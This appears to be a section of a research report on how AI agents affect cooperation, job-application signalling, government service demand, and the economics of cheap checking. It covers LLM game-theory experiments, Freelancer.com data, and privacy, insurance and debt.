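Two partners who deal with each other regularly need no bureau, because each can remember what the other did. The danger is that one accident leads to endless retaliation. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each player defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, so that a mistake occurs about once in 50 rounds. If the players punish a defection forever, they both cooperate in about 49 rounds of a 500-round game, on average. If they punish for two rounds and then forget, they both cooperate in about 94% of rounds.

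Some evidence suggests that a long memory also harms cooperation among people. *Limited Memory Optimizes Cooperation in Social Dilemma Experiments* (Ma et al., 2021) reports experiments with human subjects. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, too long a memory reduced cooperation because irrelevant details overwhelmed people and they held grudges. People normally avoid some of these problems by remembering only the outline of past events, whereas a language model can receive a word-for-word record of every round.

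Liu and colleagues tested seven freely downloadable models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and asked them to maximise their long-run total and reason in writing before each choice. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs were 100 times those used earlier in this report, so a 50% chance of another round would have been enough to support cooperation.

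They also used three other games. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant loses 2. In the public goods game, three players can each keep a point or put it in a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. In the trust game, two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect.

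The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative in five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Past rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma** | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma** | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, trust game** | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
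| **Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game** | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, trust game** | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 6.9 |

With no history, agents mostly defected, as expected of players who cannot tell whether anyone has cheated. Showing them one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply. With longer histories, the results diverged. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma at every longer length but almost stopped cooperating in the trust game, so a model's ability alone does not determine how longer histories affect its cooperation.

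In some of the 18 combinations where cooperation fell, the decline was small. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate in the trust game, for example, was 38% with 2 rounds of history and 35% with 80. Liu and colleagues are too generous in classing the other ten combinations as immune on the grounds that cooperation stayed at 95% or more. In nine of the ten, cooperation was far lower when agents could see no history, and in one it dipped to 90% even with two or more rounds visible.

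### What it is about a long record that hurts

To test whether a long record harms cooperation simply because language models handle long texts badly, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the trust game visible but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. When only the last two rounds were real, cooperation rose from 7% to 97% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 3% to 36% for GPT-OSS-20B. The amount of text had barely changed, so the defections in the record must have caused most of the loss of cooperation. A single defection provokes retaliation, and both then remain visible for the next 80 rounds.

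The invented history also raised cooperation more than forgetting alone could. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 51% of the time when it saw only two real rounds, and 97% when 78 invented friendly rounds came before them. All five models in this test differed in the same direction. A long memory of good conduct evidently builds trust, and an agent that remembers only two rounds loses that benefit as well as its grudges.

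Another experiment paired an agent that saw 2 past rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the short memory cooperated more in all five models tested. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout, at 32% versus 4%. If only one agent forgives, it can therefore end up cooperating with a partner that doesn't cooperate. Results were more mixed in the three-player public goods game. For GPT-OSS-20B, a single player with a long memory lowered the group's cooperation from 47% to 28%, but groups of Llama-4-Scout agents cooperated slightly more when some members had long memories.

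Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it gave only its choice, but in only 7% when it reasoned first. This is the most extreme case, because Liu and colleagues highlight the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most. But in the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it. Longer histories can also reduce cooperation without reasoning. When GPT-OSS-120B gave only its choice, its cooperation in the trust game fell from 91% to 2% as its history grew from 2 rounds to 80. Other studies have also found that reasoning can reduce cooperation.

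Liu and colleagues suspected that agents with long histories stop thinking about the future. In the agents' written reasoning, words about cooperation became rarer as the history grew, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. The models that kept cooperating also used more words about the future. But these word counts are weak evidence, because the list of backward-looking words includes "pattern" and "consistently", which an agent needs more often when it has more history to describe.

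The researchers therefore trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation then rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game. It also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, although the training had included neither. The researchers did not choose the examples by what the agent did, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever happens. Its opponents were copies of itself, so the test does not show whether it would stop cooperating with someone who exploited it.

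All seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and three runs per setting are few when results vary this much. For Llama-4-Scout in the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, the average was 46%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how current agents would behave. The experiment still shows that a complete history can make a cooperative language model uncooperative, even in a game where patient players have strong reason to cooperate.

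### When agents can walk away

A short history is not always better than none. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, placed 100 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane. At each of 500 steps, every agent could move and played a prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. Games with closer neighbours counted more towards its score. If both players defected, each lost a point before the adjustment for distance, so an agent surrounded by defectors was better off alone.

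The researchers gave the agents varied personalities and let them remember between zero and three past encounters with each neighbour. Without memory, the agents gathered in a large, stable cluster and cooperated 90% of the time. With one remembered encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and cooperation fell to 26%. With three, it fell to 8%, and the agents scattered across the plane.

This seems to contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, whose agents cooperated least when they had no history. But the two settings differ in what an agent without memory can see. On the plane, it saw each neighbour's current choice and could move away from a defector, so it had some protection even without memory. Memory mostly added a record of past defections. The simulation also reversed 3% of the agents' choices at random, so even cooperative neighbours sometimes appeared to defect.

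When the researchers left personality out of the instructions, cooperation fell much less, from 96% without memory to 51% with memory of three encounters. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that a few agents with suspicious or disagreeable personalities started the distrust and that memory then sustained it. What the agents wrote about the past also became more negative as their memory grew, even in the first 30 steps, before the group had settled into any pattern. These results come from a single older model. An earlier version of the study also included results from a smaller model, but the researchers have left them out until they can validate them.

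### Which kinds of forgetting matter

Cooperation without memory works only where something else protects those who cooperate, such as the ability to see what others are doing now and to leave. Most business dealings allow neither. A supplier that has already shipped the goods cannot withdraw from the deal, so its agent needs some record of who pays.

A short memory window makes sense between regular partners, who may adopt it without any law because both gain from ending a feud. The window must still be long enough for punishment to deter cheating. It must also apply to both sides, as the experiment with unequal memories shows, so a way to prove that an agent has deleted its records would be useful. An agent's memory of its own recent dealings is of little use with strangers. Tewolde and colleagues found that language models cooperate even less when their partners change from round to round,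 so a market of strangers needs some shared record.

A coarse summary of such a record looks more promising than either full detail or deletion. A company could keep a complete log for auditors and courts, while the agent that decides whether to trade sees only whether a partner has broken a promise in the past year. That would keep old quarrels out of the agent's reasoning and stop it from picking out the partners whose exclusion is about to end. The summary could also include a count of promises kept, since a long record of good conduct helped in the trust game. Liu and colleagues propose summaries and selective forgetting as future research but did not test them, so the case for using summaries with agents rests mainly on the credit model.

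Laws that require records to be deleted are for cases where everyone benefits if others forget but each gains by remembering, as lenders do with past defaults. AI agents make these laws harder to enforce, because a lender can copy a record before it expires or reconstruct it from other sources. The law would therefore have to forbid lenders from using an old default, however they learned of it, as well as require credit bureaus to delete the record. A limitation period works similarly, stopping a court from acting on a claim even if everyone still remembers it.

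## Effort as a filter: applications, complaints and public services

A job application tailored to the post is a costly signal. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of such signals in 1973, with education as his main example. They work only if they are harder for weak candidates to produce than for strong ones. Describing how to do a job takes less time for someone who knows the trade than for someone who has to look everything up first.

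Suppose a job is worth 100 to any applicant, and an employer with many openings hires everyone who sends a tailored application. Writing one takes time and effort worth 20 to a strong applicant and 120 to a weak one. A strong applicant gains 80 by applying, while a weak one would lose 20 and so doesn't apply. The employer is therefore right to assume that all the applications come from strong applicants.

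If AI cuts both costs to 1, every applicant gains 99 by writing, so they all write. With 20 strong applicants and 80 weak ones, the employer used to receive 20 letters, all from strong applicants. Now it receives 100, only a fifth from strong applicants. The letters take five times as long to read and no longer help the employer choose. Once the employer stops hiring everyone who writes, an application is worth less, but anybody with more than a 1% chance of the job still gains on average by sending one.

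The employer could respond by asking for more. Suppose AI cuts the effort of writing the old letter to 5 units for strong applicants and 10 for weak ones. To keep weak applicants away, the employer has to demand a little over ten times as much tailored material, perhaps a detailed work plan. That would take a weak applicant just over 100 units of effort and a strong one just over 50. Strong applicants then put in more than twice the effort they did before AI, although each page takes less. If writing takes both groups the same effort, no amount of extra writing can separate them.

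Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds the same effect in a model where AI companies choose their prices and features. AI can lower overall welfare in this model even when employers still identify every strong applicant. The companies can also profit from making their tools better for weaker applicants, because stronger applicants then have to buy more help to stay ahead.

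### Inconvenience as a way of rationing benefits

Effort can also determine who receives public benefits. In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a government can direct help to people in need by making it inconvenient to obtain, for example through a queue or a tedious procedure. Officials often cannot observe need directly, but if only people in real need think the benefit is worth the trouble, others will not apply. The drawback is that claimants spend time on something useless.

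Suppose a town gives a food parcel worth 60 to anyone who queues for an afternoon. For 60 poor residents, the afternoon costs only 30 each, so they queue. For 40 well-paid residents, it costs 90 each in lost earnings, so they don't. But for another 20 poor residents, who are ill, have small children to look after or would lose a shift they can't afford to miss, it costs 100 each. The queue keeps them out as well, although they may need the parcel most.

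If residents could have an AI agent claim a parcel online with almost no effort, all 120 would apply. Of the 60 new claims, 20 would come from the people the town most wanted to help and 40 from people the queue had rightly discouraged.

Complicated forms may filter applicants worse than queues do. Queueing costs well-paid people more in lost earnings, whereas educated people usually find forms easier than people who struggle to read. A government that uses paperwork to ration help can therefore end up favouring the people who need it least.

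### Ninety seconds of effort

The most detailed evidence on applications comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a written proposal and a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the site's internal records of 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model mark each proposal on nine points, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood its goal. The five points about tailoring counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. This time averaged about 90 seconds before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

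Before ChatGPT, an increase of one standard deviation in the score helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Even so little effort was informative, because workers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

By 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted a good result. Proposals from the site's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. AI-written proposals that took longer tended to score lower. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer it from the text. They also had more to read, as the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

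Other things also changed in these years, so Galdin and Silbert built a model to isolate the effect of losing the signal. In the model, abler workers find it easier to write tailored proposals. Galdin and Silbert fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the ablest fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often.

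One reason is that ratings and other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers. More able workers also tended to need higher pay, so they were hired less often when employers relied more on price. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because the savings on wages made up for hiring weaker workers. These estimates assume that proposals lose all their value, but in the real market they kept some of it.

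Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around April 2023, when Freelancer.com gave its AI writing tool to members on certain paid plans. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring more simply, by the overlap in distinctive words between the letter and the job post. The tool most helped workers whose letters had been the least tailored, which narrowed the differences between letters. After its launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting an applicant to talk) weakened by 52%.

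The link weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool. Employers could not see who had used it, so workers who still wrote every letter themselves got less credit for them. Employers paid more attention to reputation, and the link between reputation and callbacks became 22% stronger. This favours established workers over newcomers, who have no ratings.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled and workers completed. This result is compatible with the simulated losses, because the signal had weakened but not disappeared and the data end only five months after the launch. Employers could also have filled as many jobs as before with different people. But Freelancer.com is an easy case, because employers there can fall back on a public record of an applicant's past work, which most employers elsewhere don't have.

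### When AI makes experts easier to spot

AI can narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak applicants, depending on who gains more from using it, according to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026). Suppose an expert's pitch would earn 8 points without AI and a novice's would earn 5. If AI adds 1 point for the expert and 3 for the novice, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1, which ordinary variation in writing can easily hide. If AI adds 4 points for the expert and only 1 for the novice, the gap grows to 6.

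Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people, who wrote either job applications or pitches to investors. Each participant wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT. Then 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. These judges knew whether the writer had access to ChatGPT for each text, which real employers usually don't know.

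Writers' access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% overall and made the evaluators more interested in other evidence, such as a background check. However, evaluators judged the expertise of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those writers had ChatGPT. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts in this group knew the English terms of their trade and so could direct ChatGPT better than novices. Newer models need less direction, so this advantage may have shrunk since 2023.

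A tool can also improve a letter in ways that don't matter to the reader. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports experiments in which AI again improved weaker applicants' letters most, but those applicants did not receive more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters.

### The flood of requests to governments

Public offices often cannot do what employers on Freelancer.com did, because benefits claimants have no star ratings and the law may require the office to answer every request. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that an AI agent could write and file an appeal against a British council tax band for about 12p.

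Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for evidence that this was already happening. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents if these can use tools such as web search. They used language models to search the web for affected services in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as justice, benefits and public consultations. The search produced 2,288 candidates, and a human reviewer decided which to include.

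A case qualified if AI could plausibly make requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source had attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases from 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions.

Government officials blamed AI for the surge in 58 cases, or 69%, and only outside sources did so in the rest. The dataset includes only surges that someone had publicly blamed on AI, so the percentage doesn't show how common flooding is. Officials may also be wrong about the cause, and demand for some of the services was already rising before ChatGPT. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues don't estimate how much of any such rise AI caused.

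So far, agents that navigate government websites on their own have played little part. In 87% of the cases, the main cause was legally fluent text that takes little effort to produce, and people almost always handled the rest of the process themselves. This may understate the role of agents, because officials may notice AI more easily in a long letter than in a form. But if people still file most requests themselves, some of the old effort remains, and demand could rise again when agents take over the filing.

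Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, and both changes occurred in 42. Some letters to the German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The strain has been moderate overall. Schmitz and colleagues think the services most at risk are those, such as courts and tax offices, where success is worth money and only the difficulty of applying has held demand down.

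Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, mostly with small measures such as guidance on using AI. The table shows three other kinds of response.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to handle requests | 21 | Brazil improved its detection of AI-generated medical certificates |
| Making requests harder | 14 | Japan blocked certain internet addresses from a consultation on energy |
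| Redesigning the service | 13 | South Korea introduced a way to verify the case numbers in court filings |

Making requests harder is the fastest response, since an office that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once, but redesigning a service properly can take years. Earlier surges suggest that new obstacles usually work, so Schmitz and colleagues don't expect public services to collapse. They worry that governments will add obstacles because nothing else is ready in time. A cap on the number of requests wouldn't help in the 34 cases where requests became more complex but not more numerous.

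### Valid claims that nobody used to make

Many of the extra requests probably come from people who already had a good claim. A tedious procedure deters people whenever the trouble exceeds what they expect to gain, whether or not their claim is legally valid. Governments often count on this. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, not on how many are entitled. Some governments deliberately keep obstacles in place to hold claims down. These obstacles disproportionately deter people who are poor, vulnerable or unused to computers.

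Schmitz and colleagues found that most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith. A few involved fraud or organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to the registration of American voters. But someone can make an invalid claim in good faith, and they did not measure how many of the extra claims were valid.

Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants in the German courts had become more likely to win. But if their chances stayed the same, 55% more cases would mean 55% more people winning benefits that an office had wrongly refused. Before AI, many of those additional winners would have accepted the refusal.

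More people could benefit even if the success rate falls. Say a court used to hear 100 cases a month and uphold 40, and now hears 155 and upholds 51. Each month, 11 more people get what the law promised them. But the success rate has dropped from 40% to 33%, which an overworked judge might take as proof that AI produces bad claims.

### Officials' time as a shared resource

These gains require more of officials' time, which all claimants share and none pays for by the hour. When writing was tiring, people limited their demands on that time by stopping after a page or two and letting small grievances go. An AI agent doesn't tire, so its user has little reason to stop. Claimants therefore face a social dilemma, in which a longer letter may slightly improve one person's chances but the extra reading delays everyone else, including those who write briefly.

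Delays can grow quickly. An office that can decide 100 claims a week and receives 95 has no backlog. If claims rise by 55%, it receives about 147 a week and falls behind by 47 each week. After a year, almost 2,500 claims are waiting, and a new claimant waits about 25 weeks for a decision. Unless officials can recognise urgent cases early, someone who is about to lose their home waits as long as someone disputing a small charge.

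People's willingness to persist used to give officials some idea of how urgent a case was. It was a poor guide, because a healthy retired person could pursue a trivial complaint for months while a sick person gave up on a serious one. Officials deciding benefit claims lose little without this signal, because the law defines who is entitled and they can check income records or medical evidence. They mainly lack time, which more staff and simpler forms can ease. TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services* notes that a government can sometimes remove the need to claim by paying eligible people automatically. That would save officials the time spent reading claims and also reach people who never applied.

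Public consultations lose more, because the effort of writing a response was part of the evidence. When 500 residents each wrote their own objection to a new building, the council knew that 500 people cared enough to spend an evening on it. If an objection takes a minute to produce, identity checks can still show that 500 different people sent one, but neither those checks nor faster reading can show how much the building matters to them. Authorities in Germany and Japan have already dismissed consultation responses in batches, and may have ignored residents who spent an evening writing their own.

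## When checking is expensive: privacy, insurance, debt and trust

People rarely check up on each other as much as they could. Neighbours don't look up one another's court records, and the police don't stop every driver who goes slightly too fast, because a check usually takes more time or money than it is worth. AI is lowering that cost. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports that grading about 4,000 picture captions cost $6,480 with graduate students and $11.67 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cheaper checks make it easier to catch cheats, but they also threaten some arrangements that work only because people don't check.

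### Privacy without a law

Nobody needed a law against reading the contents of a closed bag from across the street, because nobody could do it. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls this kind of obstacle a latent structural constraint. Unlike an explicit constraint such as a fence, which somebody built to keep people out, a latent one is a side effect of the current state of technology. It protects people much as a legal right would, but when a new device removes it, they have no statute to rely on, and lawmakers may not notice the loss until it has happened. Surden's main example is the radio tag, a chip that a scanner can read through a closed bag.

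Surden wants lawmakers to look for these hidden protections before a technology spreads, and to decide which ones to replace with laws. A law could be better than the obstacle it replaces. Old archives that are hard to search stop a stalker, but they also stop someone looking for a lost relative. A law can forbid the first search and allow the second.

The US Supreme Court protected an obstacle of this kind in 1989. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a man whose family company was suspected of winning defence contracts improperly. Any convictions were already in public records at courthouses or police stations. The Court still let the FBI withhold its summary, because a computerised record in one place exposes a person far more than papers scattered across the country. It used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when their records are scattered.

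The ruling limits what federal agencies must release, but it doesn't stop anyone from compiling their own summary. If a clerk paid $30 an hour needs an hour to search each of 30 counties' records, an employer spends $900 per applicant and will do this only for sensitive jobs. If an AI agent can search the same records online for $3, the employer can check every applicant, and landlords can check every tenant. The difficulty of searching then protects people only where the records are still on paper.

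Privacy law may be slow to fill the gap. American courts often ask what privacy people reasonably expect, and those expectations can shrink as people get used to being watched. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan argue that the law ignores small intrusions, such as a doorbell camera, and that each one makes the next seem normal. They prefer bans and rules on product design to a standard that moves with public expectations. They also think privacy will inevitably be lost without such changes, which seems too strong. In 2018, for example, the Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to mobile phone location records, although most people carried a mobile phone by then.

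### Fines for the few who get caught

Low enforcement also protects people who break minor rules. *Ideal Enforcement* (Smith, Michael and Ehsani, 2024) uses traffic law to show how automation and enforcement by private parties could lead to penalties for far more violations. Legislators set many of today's penalties assuming that the police would catch few offenders.

In the simplest economic account, how well a fine deters people depends on its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose driving slightly too fast does $2 of harm per trip on average. If the police catch one such trip in 100, a $200 fine makes the driver's expected cost equal to the harm. If cameras catch every trip, the same fine is 100 times the harm, and a commuter who speeds on ten trips in a week owes $2,000.

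A legislature can correct this by cutting the fine to $2. Drivers then face the same average cost as before, and nobody pays $200 for something 99 others did for free. Police officers also lose the power to choose which speeding drivers to stop, which they can use unfairly. The main difficulty is that a city that keeps the money has little reason to cut the fine.

It is harder to set the right penalty for some violations. A driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital should probably break the speed limit, and an officer who stops her can let her go. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, contrasts a speed bump, which a driver can still take fast at the risk of damaging the car, with a control module that makes speeding impossible. He also discusses a proposal for personal speed limits that change with the weather and the driver's experience, so one driver's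 limit might be 51.2 miles per hour on a particular rainy afternoon. Günther criticizes the hope that AI could remove all deviation from the law. A personal limit would allow for the injured passenger only if somebody had anticipated that case.

### Two farmers and a forecast

Ignorance can make an insurance deal possible. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that accurate information can leave everyone worse off, even if it is free. Suppose two farmers would each harvest 100 sacks of grain, but a hailstorm will destroy one harvest and is equally likely to hit either. If the farmers agree to split the surviving harvest equally, each is sure of 50 sacks.

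A common way to model dislike of risk is to score how well off a person is as the square root of what they have, so the first few sacks matter most. With the agreement, each farmer scores √50, or about 7.07. Without it, each has an even chance of scoring 10 or 0, which averages 5. A farmer would also score 5 with a guaranteed 25 sacks, so the agreement, which guarantees 50, is worth 25 sacks to each of them.

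If a forecaster announces which farm will be hit by the storm before the farmers have signed, the farmer who will be spared has no reason to sign. Judged from the day before the announcement, each farmer's prospects fall from 7.07 to 5, even though the forecast is correct and free.

A secret forecast does similar damage. If one farmer may have seen it, the other has to wonder why the first wants to share, since a farmer who had seen it would want to share only if he expected to lose his crop. Two farmers with AI agents might therefore fail to agree even if neither agent had looked at a forecast, because neither farmer could prove that his agent hadn't.

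The forecast does no harm if the farmers sign the insurance contract before it arrives. Without insurance, it can still help if the threatened farmer can use the warning to bring in part of the crop early. In this example, the forecast is worth having once he can save more than about 17 sacks.

Insurers that use AI to predict losses create the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 1% of households will have a fire that costs $50,000, and nobody can tell which households are most at risk. An insurer that only covers its costs charges everyone $500. If an AI agent can show that nine-tenths of the households have a risk of 0.2% and the rest a risk of 8.2%, competition pushes the premiums to $100 and $4,100. Everyone can still insure against a fire, but nobody can insure against turning out to be a high-risk household. (The high premium may at least persuade such a household to replace its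 wiring.)

A rule against using the predictions has to bind every insurer, just as a rule against using old loan defaults has to bind every lender. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from using genetic tests to set premiums, but the law didn't cover life insurance. Even if a rule binds every insurer, customers may learn their own risk. Those at high risk then buy more cover, which raises the common premium, and lower-risk customers drop out unless the law requires everyone to have insurance.

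### Debt that nobody examines

The economists Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström apply similar reasoning to debt that banks and companies use almost like cash. A company that accepts a short-term claim on Monday may want to sell it on Tuesday to pay wages. They argue that such claims are easy to sell because examining them isn't worth the effort for anyone.

Suppose a claim pays 100 with probability 0.99 and 60 otherwise. Its price is its average payoff, 99.6. A buyer who checks the claim first avoids paying 99.6 for something worth 60, which saves 39.6 in one case out of 100. The check is therefore worth 0.01 × 39.6, or about 0.40, so everybody checks if it costs 0.10 and nobody does if it costs 1.

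A share with the same price might pay either 140 or 59.2 with equal probability. Its average payout would also be 99.6, but checking would on average save the buyer 0.5 × 40.4, or 20.2. Buyers would therefore check the share even if checking cost 1. Debt avoids this because it nearly always pays the same amount, so buyers have little to find out.

When everybody checks, each sale costs an extra 0.10, and the company that needs to pay wages also runs a 1% risk of getting only 60 for its claim. Previously, it could sell the claim for 99.6 whatever its true quality. To discourage buyers from making a 0.10 check, it would have to lower its price to 70, because 0.01 × (70 − 60) = 0.10. Companies would have to keep more cash in reserve instead.

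AI could plausibly make a check this cheap. An agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 can read a 300-page prospectus for a little over a dollar. On a claim with a $1 million face value, the check in the example would be worth almost $4,000. But reading the documents helps only if they show whether the claim is bad, and the relevant facts may be in thousands of borrowers' bank accounts.

It is also unclear whether a market without checking is better. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many investors bought securities backed by mortgages without looking closely at the loans, so lenders had less reason to be careful. Then house prices fell. In the example, if the chance of the bad outcome rises from 1% to 5%, the claim's average payment falls only from 99.6 to 98. But a check now saves 0.05 × 38, or 1.90, so buyers start checking even if it costs 1. Those who can't check may refuse to buy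 at all, and similar doubts can start a bank run. If AI agents had been checking all along, lenders might have made fewer bad loans, and the bad news might have come out gradually.

A guarantee can make it safe for buyers not to check. If a government or a well-funded company promises that the claim will pay at least 98, a check is worth only about 0.02, so buyers skip it even if it costs only 0.10. Deposit insurance already does this for ordinary savers, who rarely read their bank's accounts.

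### Being trusted at work

An employer may benefit from choosing not to check on people. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with pairs of subjects. In each pair, the agent had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the principal received 2 points for each one given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum, at no cost, or leave the agent free to choose any amount.

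A selfish agent would give nothing if free to choose and only the minimum if one were imposed, so imposing a minimum should always increase what the agent gives. The table shows the average number of points agents gave up for each of three minimums.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Points given when imposed | Points given when left free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
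| 20 | 25.4 | 17.4 |

With a minimum of 10, principals who trusted the agent could expect 46 points, and those who did not could expect 35. Only the minimum of 20 was high enough to make up for the agents' reaction. Most of the agents who gave less under control said they saw the control as a sign of distrust.

Later studies found the same reaction but a smaller effect. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the experiment four times with the two lower minimums and 476 subjects. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. In a further experiment, 228 subjects were paid the same whatever they chose, and the costs of control then clearly outweighed its benefits. People may resent control more when responding to it costs them nothing.

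Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control*, studied the question in real online work. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid jobs, earned $1 for recording information from 20 photographs of lacrosse matches. They then did another 20, and the researchers told some of them that they would get no pay if they marked more than 8 as unreadable. These workers' output fell by 5.5% overall, by 20.5% on the hardest third of the photographs, and by 8.7% among those who had put in the most time before the rule.

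Herz and Zihlmann deliberately chose a rule that was easy to evade, since a lazy worker could call a photograph readable and type nonsense. Their experiment therefore measures the harm of control without most of its usual benefit. The results on difficult tasks matter most for employers whose staff's work is hard to measure.

People may react differently when a machine does the checking. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025), 244 people moved sliders on a screen for pay, and either another participant or an algorithm decided whether they had to reach a minimum. Workers performed better when a person imposed the minimum, but they were less likely to trust that person with any money afterwards. When the algorithm imposed it, their performance did not change. The algorithm chose at random, although the participants didn't know this, so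 the result may not apply to a system that picks out particular workers.

Automated checking takes little effort, but it can also lower the quality of the work being checked. Almog and colleagues asked 208 people to write captions and told them who would judge the work. Those who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, but spent less time on each, 85 seconds instead of 94. Their captions were worse than others of the same length. They also seemed almost twice as likely to use outside tools, judging from pasted text.

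Many employers monitor their staff anyway. A 2022 investigation cited by Scientific American found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the US tracked individual workers' productivity, often in real time.

### Contracts that need checking

Other deals never happen because checking is too expensive. Robert Townsend explained why in his 1979 model of costly state verification, in which one party has to pay to find out what happened to the other. Suppose a farmer harvests either 100 sacks or 20, with equal probability, and only the farmer sees the result. An insurer would like to take the surplus in good years and make up the shortfall in bad ones. Without checks, the farmer would report a bad year every time, so the insurer offers no insurance.

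If the insurer checks every report of a bad year, the farmer has no reason to lie. The farmer can then get the average harvest of 60 sacks every year, minus the average cost of the checks. By the square-root measure used above, being uninsured is as good for the farmer as getting about 52.4 sacks every year for certain. The insurer checks in only half the years, so insurance is worthwhile if a check costs less than about 15 sacks. If a check costs 20 sacks, the farmer stays uninsured. If an AI agent can check with satellite images for 2 sacks, the farmer gets 59 sacks every year.

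The same logic helps explain why an ordinary loan has a fixed repayment. As long as the borrower pays, the lender doesn't need to know how the business is doing and has to examine the books only after a default. If checks were cheap enough, more lenders could accept lower repayments in bad years, and fewer firms would fail after one poor season.

Better monitoring also deters cheating between regular partners. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperation required a continuation probability δ of at least 1/2, assuming that players notice every defection. If they notice each defection only with probability q, δ must be at least 1/(1 + q). When players notice one defection in ten, the threshold is about 0.91, so cooperation survives only in relationships that both sides expect to last.

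Inspectors may also become more reliable. An inspector who finds few violations is tempted to stop looking, and the violations then return. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) show in *Dynamic Monitoring* that this temptation is weaker when inspections also produce useful data, because the inspector keeps watching to learn. People then break the rules less often.

### When more monitoring only makes more work

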